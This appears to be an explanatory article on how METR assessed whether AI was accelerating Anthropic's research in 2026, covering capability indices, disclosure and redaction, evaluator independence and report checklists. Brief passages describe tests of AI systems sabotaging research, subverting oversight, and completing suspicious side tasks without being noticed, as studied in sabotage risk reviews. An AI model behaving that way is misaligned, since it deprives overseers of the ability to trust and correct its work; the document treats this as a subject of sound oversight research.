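The choice of baseline can matter as much as the wording. Suppose an index of ability rose by 10 points in one year and 15 in the next, and is now rising by 24 a year. That is 1.9 times the average rate of those two years, but only 1.6 times the faster rate. A company that used the average as its baseline would be close to declaring that the pace of progress had doubled, while one that used the fastest rate, as Anthropic's policy does, would not.

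### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself. It also saw data on computing power, headcount and AI use.

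The main public evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. In the standard form of the method, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

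A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the benchmark's steepness is 0.2 and the model's ability is 10 points higher than its difficulty, the model should score about 88%. A computer fits the abilities and difficulties to all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this makes it possible to estimate a model's ability from only some of the benchmarks. Developers can therefore add hard tests and retire saturated ones without starting a new series.

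METR fitted one trend to the index before October 2025 and another after. The second was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

That interval leaves out some of the largest uncertainties. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit like metres or seconds, so its scale depends on assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. If those assumptions stretch the upper end of the scale, recent progress looks faster. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

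Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This is just outside the interval for Anthropic's models alone, which is possible because the interval doesn't account for the choice of models.

METR suggested two explanations for the gap. The first is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, so some of the later rise was only a correction and 1.9 overstates the acceleration. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, rivals' scores would overstate their models' abilities, and Anthropic's own series would be a better guide to Anthropic's progress. METR could test the second explanation by giving models from several companies tasks that none of them had seen.

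The two series also measure different things, because a combined series can change pace when one company overtakes another. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a similar effect in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

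The choice of baseline also affects the figure. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures had already sped up, apparently around when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, arrived in 2024. If so, METR's baseline already includes some faster progress, and a comparison with earlier years would give a higher figure.

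METR relied on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic didn't allow it to publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that testers can grade. The team would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Nobody knows how well the finding applies to open-ended work, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

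### What the unreleased models added

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That would have very different consequences from a lasting change of pace. A company that gains an extra six months of progress once and then returns to its old pace will still be six months ahead of the old trend two years later, while a company whose pace has doubled for good will be two years ahead.

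The unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, in the system card for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in a system card for one of its Haiku models. Including recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. These estimates use different sets of models, so they don't show that the pace rose from 1.5 to 1.9 within a few weeks. To measure a change, Anthropic would have to recalculate the earlier estimates with the same method.

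Even a good index can miss a gain in a particular ability. On Anthropic's version of the index, the unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on CoBench, which asks models to find the causes of real problems that the company has since solved, Model 2 was 12.5 points ahead, at 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff. CoBench is more relevant than the index as a warning about automated research, though it is harder for outsiders to check.

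### "Below 2" and "about 2"

The public version of Anthropic's August report said AI had considerably sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more than "less than 2".

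METR was right about this. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but readers could reasonably take it to mean that the threshold was still some way off, since a factor of 1.2 is also below 2. Anyone who read the private wording would have started preparing for the possibility that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

METR's later interval gives a rough estimate of that possibility by the autumn. If readers treat 1.5 to 2.8 as a range of probable values around 1.9, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 40%. Reporting only "below 2" leaves out this probability, which companies need because they may act at different thresholds. A company that took precautions only when a crossing was more likely than not would wait, while one that took them at a 5% chance, as in the earlier example of safeguards, would have acted long before.

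Anthropic could have told the public, "Our central estimate is just under 2. We think it is more likely too high than too low, but the true figure may well exceed 2." This would not have given competitors any sensitive information.

"Twice as fast" can describe several quantities, which is part of the difficulty. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison between the company's research with AI and the same research without it. METR's index compares current progress with past progress. The two comparisons can give different results because things other than the use of AI have also changed over time.

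METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase by October, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the current pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace would be 1.2 without it. Progress is then twice as fast as it used to be, but about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Both "about 2" and "below 2" would be correct, so a report has to state whether it is comparing current progress with the old pace or with the pace without AI.

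Public statements about the threshold differed too. In early November, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that same week (the document a company files before selling shares to the US public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

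A prospective investor who read only the S-1 would think that the crossing had not yet happened. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that an outside assessment mattered here because AI companies themselves have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR in, especially just before a share sale.

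The public still learned of the possible crossing late, from METR's report on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. At twice the old pace, sixteen weeks brings as much progress as more than seven months did before. An acceleration can therefore make an adequate reporting schedule too slow. A developer could publish a short notice whenever a model passes an early-warning threshold and leave the full analysis for its next risk report.

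### Steady progress while AI does more of the work

Two statements from one company can seem to contradict each other because they rely on different measures. Suppose a developer reports in October that AI has not significantly sped up its progress. Its index of ability has risen at a steady rate. AI now writes most of its code, but people still have to steer nine out of ten code changes.

A month later, the company's chief executive tells an interviewer that AI's help in building new models was a major factor in its recent gains.

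Both statements could be true. The report compares the pace of progress with its past trend, while the chief executive explains what caused the gains without giving a baseline. AI could be doing a large share of the work but only keeping progress at its old rate, because new improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The chief executive may also have been thinking of newer models than those the report covered.

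We can't answer the question from the share of code changes that people steer, because that share measures how independently AI works. A programmer who steers every change might still finish five times as many with AI's help. The statements would be harder to reconcile if the report had attributed a particular model's gains to more computing power and the chief executive had credited AI for the same gains.

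The developer could clear this up by publishing its index for each model, with the dates of internal use and its estimate of how much AI contributed. Outsiders still shouldn't rank it against Anthropic on that basis unless both companies used the same benchmarks and baseline. A steady trend at one company doesn't disprove an acceleration at another, since they may use AI differently.

### Why people's own estimates need checking

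Asking staff how much AI helps them is quick and cheap, but their answers can be badly wrong. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 real coding tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it.

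The trial is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far more capable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described newer data on how AI speeds up software developers. In this follow-up, some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for a study. A trial will underestimate the benefit of AI if the people who benefit most decline to take part or withhold the tasks on which AI would help most. The 2025 trial still shows that people who use a tool every day can misjudge even whether it saves them time.

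In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the change in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. This makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, roughly when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it isn't a direct test of the survey. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains.

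Counting output avoids relying on memory but has its own problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and the result depends heavily on that assumption, since AI may write longer code for the same job.

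The largest number comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff on the company's messaging system in October. On average, they said that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is also compatible with METR's estimate that models were improving twice as fast, because progress depends on more than researchers' work.

Cotra explains the relationship with a simple model in which progress comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to become twice as fast, methods must improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to contribute twice as much as computing power, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

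Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to get 4 to 9 times as much done. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is close to the staff's own estimate of 12.

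That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because nearly any number from the polls would have matched some version of the model. If methods must improve three times as fast, the square-root rule gives 9, but the answer is about 5 if labour matters twice as much as computing power for experiments, and 27 if it matters half as much. The calculation is more useful as a warning against comparing a staff member's "12 times faster" directly with a threshold of 2.

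### Fourteen indicators

A company's overall pace of progress shows an acceleration only after it has begun, so anyone who wants earlier warning has to look at how the company does its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen indicators of how much of AI research is automated, how this affects progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

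| Indicator | What could serve as an early sign |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks, such as reproducing papers or choosing ideas to test | Rising scores suggest that AI could soon do more of the research |
| Trials comparing AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | AI alone outperforms the others, so people may be adding little |
| Tests of whether oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research | The company catches a smaller share of attempts |
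| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Models misbehave more, so they need closer oversight |
| Computing power needed to reach a given score | It falls faster for a sustained period, so methods are improving faster |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Teams that make models more capable gain more than safety teams |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | AI begins to influence research priorities, training runs or releases |
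| How researchers divide their time | They spend less time checking AI's work |
| Share of AI-produced work with defects, at each level of oversight | More errors get past reviewers |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | They become more frequent or more serious |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | The company needs fewer people, or a few pull far ahead of the rest |
| How the company divides its computing power | A larger share goes to running models for internal work |
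| Computing power's share of research spending | It rises, so machines may be replacing labour |
| What AI may do with and without human approval | AI gets permission to take more significant actions alone |

Several of these would have been misleading on their own at Anthropic. A company that automates its research might eventually employ fewer researchers, but Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. A company's staff can therefore grow while it rapidly automates. Spending on computing power can also rise because chips get more expensive or the company trains larger models.

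Chan and colleagues recommend using the indicators together. If AI plays a larger part in important decisions and reviewers also find more defects in its work, the combination is more worrying than either change alone. Comparing indicators can also help identify a cause. If staff report large gains while the computing power needed for a given score falls no faster than before, AI may be saving them time without speeding up progress.

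Companies could start with the easier measures. They already have data on headcount and spending, and Chan and colleagues consider listing what AI may do without approval to be one of the most feasible ways to track oversight. Tracking defects by level of oversight takes much more effort, because someone has to label which work AI produced and how closely people checked it. Where numbers are commercially sensitive, governments could collect them in confidence and publish industry totals.

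Industry totals would show whether AI research was becoming more automated across the industry, but they could hide a sharp change at one company. Suppose four companies of equal size each spend 20% of their computing power on running models for internal work, and one of them doubles its share to 40%. The industry average rises only to 25%. Whoever collects the figures in confidence should therefore also track each company's figures over time and decide in advance how large a change calls for a closer look.

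## What to withhold, and how outsiders can check it

Most capability reports involve a choice about what to withhold, as when a developer gives figures to a government in confidence. The developer in the running example could publish all 100 troubleshooting questions with the model's answers so that readers could check the score of 60. But someone trying to make a weapon could also read the correct answers, and the developer's next model might memorize them during training.

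### Four reasons for secrecy

The most serious reason to withhold details is that they can help attackers. If the model correctly explains why a dangerous experiment failed, the explanation is as useful in a published report as in a private chat, and filters on the model can't stop anyone from reading the report. An attacker could even use a list of the topics on which the model did best to decide where to start. A developer can't take back what it has published, and one malicious reader could do more harm than thousands of honest readers could prevent by checking the score.

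Publishing a test's questions can also make the test unreliable, because later models may train on them. The developer then can no longer spot a sudden jump in ability by comparing new scores with old ones.

Developers also have trade secrets, such as training methods that are expensive to work out. A company that had to publish those methods whenever it reported a risk would have a reason to report fewer risks.

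Finally, some details could speed up rivals. Suppose a developer finds that AI helps its researchers most when the AI designs experiments in a particular way. If the developer publishes this method as evidence of how fast it is progressing, competitors can copy the method, and everyone has less time to prepare. This is a real safety reason to withhold the method, but withholding it also suits the company's commercial interests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is giving the safety reason honestly or using it to hide bad news.

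All four reasons apply to particular details, and a developer can usually publish something useful without them.

| Reason | What the developer can still publish | Who could check the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Details could help attackers | The danger it tested for, the score, the threshold and a harmless sample question | A government agency or a specialist evaluator |
| Publication would spoil the test | The number of questions, who wrote them, the marking rule and some retired questions | Researchers who agree not to share the questions or train models on them |
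| Details are trade secrets | Scores, dates and rounded figures, such as "two to four times as much computing power" | An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Details could speed up rivals | The conclusion, the developer's confidence in it and which way the withheld evidence points | An evaluator with no ties to a competitor, or a government agency |

None of these reasons normally justifies a developer withholding the number of attempts, the number of refusals or the standard error, even in a report on biological weapons, because leaving them out doesn't protect anyone.

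### Giving more detail to fewer people

*Graded disclosure* means giving more detail to smaller groups. In the running example, the public could get the score, the test conditions and the argument connecting the score to the threshold. Vetted researchers could also get the questions and answers, except any that describe dangerous steps. An independent evaluator could get everything, including a version of the model without safeguards and interviews with staff. A government agency could also compare the model's answers with classified knowledge of real weapons programmes.

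Small groups are safer because every additional reader might leak something. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five readers and 39% with 50. But five readers are more likely than 50 to overlook a mistake. The developer should therefore set the access level for each detail separately. If it restricts the whole report as tightly as its most dangerous page, hardly anyone will check the statistics.

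Unlike the other groups, governments can demand evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. But governments can also have their own reasons for secrecy, so if a developer shows its evidence only to officials, the public still has to rely on people it can't check.

### Attestations and redaction statements

In an *attestation*, an independent body confirms that it has seen withheld details and reports what it found. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers omit hazardous details from a model report, show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's attestation in the report.

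An attestation should describe what the evaluator did, because a reviewer who writes only "We have reviewed the evaluation" might have spent an hour on it. Suppose the developer in the running example withholds 30 of its 100 questions. The evaluator could write: "We read all 100 questions, marked the answers ourselves, and also got a score of 60. The model got 19 of the 30 unpublished questions right, and we found them about as hard as the others." Readers would then know that the developer hadn't hidden the model's best answers.

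A redaction statement serves a similar purpose when a developer removes passages from a document. Readers should be able to learn from it whether the developer removed anything, why, and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good early example. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons held up, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected METR's disagreements with the report.

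The redactions were small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trained its models and how one generation differed from the next. METR confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, so readers knew that the rest of the text was complete. METR thought one group of redacted figures mattered to its assessment because they helped rule out a dramatic difference in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. It agreed that the figures should stay private but asked Anthropic to summarize them. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4.

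METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, but it published the checklist. This is a useful compromise because other experts can see what the evaluator asked and point out what it missed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, contained five redactions. Anthropic attributed one of them to "public safety reasons", but METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be more accurate. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. These corrections are minor, but a company that expects someone to check its reasons for redacting text has a reason to state them carefully.

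### What a redaction statement can miss

Readers can at least see where a report has been redacted, but if a developer leaves a piece of evidence out entirely, they may not know that it exists.

While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR learned from private correspondence that some of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems. These experiments tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Anthropic thought its score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR published the information, but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave this and other privately shared facts out of the report.

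Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a clearer case. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, and only summarized their results. METR didn't assess whether it was appropriate to leave out the rest. A reader who counted redactions would have thought this report more open than the one on Opus 4.6, although METR found the evidence withheld from this report far more important. An evaluator should therefore cover omissions as well as redactions, for example by listing the main unpublished evidence it saw.

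An attestation should also identify the version it covers. METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, from 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the March version, and promised a new review if any further changes materially affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a developer could revise a report after the review and keep the evaluator's endorsement.

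### A veto or a right to redact

The value of an attestation depends on whether the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one. Suppose an evaluator reviews ten models and considers three of them too risky. If developers can veto publication and they block two of the three unfavourable reviews, the public will see eight reviews, seven of them favourable. Every published review may be honest, but together they make the models look safer than they are. If developers can only redact details, all ten conclusions will appear, though some may come with very little evidence.

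METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR would publish. This gave them considerable control, though less than a veto over the whole report. METR addressed this by stating that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

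Under the terms for the November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its findings by default, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) states that, under the wider arrangement between the two organizations, Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

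Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up rivals. METR said so at the top of its assessment and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The November terms were better than a veto, even though the public saw less evidence than in METR's earlier reviews. METR could still publish two findings that a company with a veto could have blocked. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it revealed that the private version of Anthropic's August report had put the speed-up closer to 2 than the public wording suggested, as Brinsa recounts.

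Readers could therefore still learn METR's overall judgement, how uncertain it was, and that it didn't rest on the public index alone. Mowshowitz went further and took METR to be implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case. That may be right, but much of that evidence was ambiguous, so readers can't assume that all of it pointed to faster progress.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, which was the greater loss. Bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, will partly determine whether the acceleration continues. Readers got an estimate of the current speed but little evidence about what might slow it down. If Anthropic had allowed it, METR could have told readers more without exposing the details by writing something like, "The redacted evidence raised our estimate slightly and made us less certain of it."

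Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also suggested that Congress read the full version, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Can an evaluator work inside the company and stay independent?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the six-member team equipment and office space. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

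Anthropic argues for embedding evaluators because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. It would rather let outsiders see nearly as much as the company does and publish their reasoned conclusions. This has a clear advantage over sending documents to a reviewer, because an evaluator with access to internal systems can look for what the company didn't think to include. Even preparing for an outside review can help, since Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity break-in while staff were gathering files for METR.

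Evaluators who depend on a company for access may become reluctant to criticize it. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, noted that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight. Even honest METR staff could be affected. Anthropic grants the access voluntarily and can decline to renew it, and METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices, where they may come to share the assumptions of the people around them.

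In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR discloses on its website that several companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that uses a company's computers, offices and models depends on it operationally, at least somewhat, though it is hard to see how anyone could inspect internal systems otherwise.

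METR's record is mixed evidence on whether it is independent of Anthropic. In its 2026 reviews, it repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as a captured evaluator would. But it also called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment far from adequate. And just before the company sold shares to the public, METR reported that Anthropic might have crossed an early-warning threshold, a report that a captured evaluator would have had every reason to delay. A more convincing test of METR's independence will come when it thinks a risk is high and Anthropic disagrees.

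METR has warned against reading too much into its involvement. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anything or was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Its access has grown greatly since then, but six people still can't check everything a large company does.

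A company can make its evaluators more independent by using more than one and by guaranteeing them access for a fixed period, whatever they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Her employer may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but she is right about repeatable tests, because a second evaluator can use them to check the first one's results.

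### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

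Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. The accounts may be partly compatible, because an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share something company policy doesn't allow. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, and the evaluator won't know what they held back.

A written agreement between the company and the evaluator, made before a review begins, could reduce this problem. It could set out what staff may share, through which channels, and who decides in doubtful cases. The company could also promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Evaluators can also ask the company directly about retaliation and complaints. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents it relied on.

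### What audit cards ask evaluators to disclose

Readers can judge an evaluator's independence only if they know the terms it worked under. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues propose in *Audit Cards* (2025) that every evaluation report include this information in a standard form. An audit card covers who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each item, it should also give the evaluators' reasons, assumptions and limitations.

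The table fills in a short card for METR's November assessment, using details from METR and Bot Mutiny.

| Feature | METR's November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|
| Who | A nonprofit evaluator, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| What | How much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic |
| How | About fifteen interviews and a review of internal data over eleven weeks |
| Access and resources | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models' scores, and forecasts for a future model |
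| Integrity | No payment from Anthropic, but free tokens |
| Review | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

A complete card would also give the value of the tokens, explain how Anthropic chose METR, and state who funds the rest of METR's work.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how much information they gave about each feature, from 0 (none) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero on integrity, including all seven from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, the reports whose value depends most on independence.

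These scores measure disclosure rather than quality. A report that stated and justified its lack of outside review could get full marks for that feature. The card lets readers see whether an evaluator is free to publish its conclusions or needs the developer's permission, though it can't make the evaluator independent.

### When the ability itself is sensitive

A developer can usually reveal that its model has a dangerous ability and withhold only the details. But with cryptography, even a short description of what the model found could help an attacker. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that keeps the same method wouldn't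 remove them.

The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did publish that the US government's new post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and are unaffected, which is what most organizations need to know to act. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, a step their old plans had put several years away.

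Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms affected by the encryption flaws they say their models found. Naming one would tell attackers where to look, and even knowing that a weakness exists makes it easier to find. But withholding the names also leaves people guessing which algorithms are affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies didn't say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve mathematics, which Bitcoin uses to confirm that an owner has authorized a payment. Bitcoin's price rose briefly that day, then fell back.

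Official descriptions of the danger were hard to reconcile. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the weaknesses "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if, for example, attacks are still impractical but an enemy could store encrypted messages now and read them in a few years. The agencies could have explained the difference without naming an algorithm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to* (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. Someone who read only the NSA's notice might have concluded the opposite.

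According to a summary by the news site Digg, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their statement, the companies announced no pause and wrote that they test these abilities to learn what a model can do before they release it and to give defenders time to act.

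They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Her piece *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives her argument some support, since a third group might find them too.

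Whether a pause would help depends on how adversaries would learn of further weaknesses. If they can find the weaknesses with their own models, a pause only delays defenders. If they would mostly have to steal the findings from American companies, a pause would slow them down too, and defenders could use the time to replace vulnerable systems. Goldwasser's argument is strong in the first case and much weaker in the second. It isn't an argument for publishing the methods, which she didn't call for.

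In July, Anthropic had been far more open. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish both without putting anyone at risk.

Outsiders could also check the July results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. An attack that only saves some time, like the one on AES, is harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof often needs an expert's review.

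A company with a secret attack that completely breaks a signature method could prove its claim without handing over the code. An independent cryptographer would create a new key, keep the secret part, and ask the company to sign a message of the cryptographer's choosing. A valid signature would show that the attack works without revealing how. The cryptographer would have to know which algorithm the attack breaks, so this test suits a government agency or a few vetted experts, who could then publish an attestation.

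The companies' statement leaves out much of what a capability claim normally includes, such as which models found the weaknesses, how much people helped and how long the work took. The exact dates would help readers judge how fast AI is improving at cryptography. The companies could commit now to publishing them once critical systems have moved to the new standards, when the dates would be of little use to an attacker.

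## Judging a finished report: checklists and legal duties

Any reader of a capability report can check whether it contains the information needed to judge its conclusion, even though few can interview the developer's staff or examine its unreleased models, as METR does. A checklist helps because omissions in a long document are hard to notice.

### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society before publishing the first version of their standard, STREAM, in August 2025. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities and has 28 criteria in six categories.

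| Category | Number of criteria | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability? |
| Building and marking the test | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and did anyone check it? |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which prompts, tools and time limits did the model have? |
| The model's performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score? |
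| Comparison with people or other models | 5 | Who took the test for comparison, and how did the developer find them? |
| Interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the conclusion? |

On each criterion, a report earns 1 point for meeting the full standard, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum and 0 for anything less. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or standard error beside the score, and the full standard also requires the number of times the developer ran the test.

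McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full marks on every criterion that applies. The standard is strict, but a total score wouldn't show which information is missing. For example, a reader who knows everything about a test except how the developer prompted the model can't tell whether a low score is reassuring.

All the information has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. But the developer doesn't lose marks for withholding sensitive details if an independent body attests to them.

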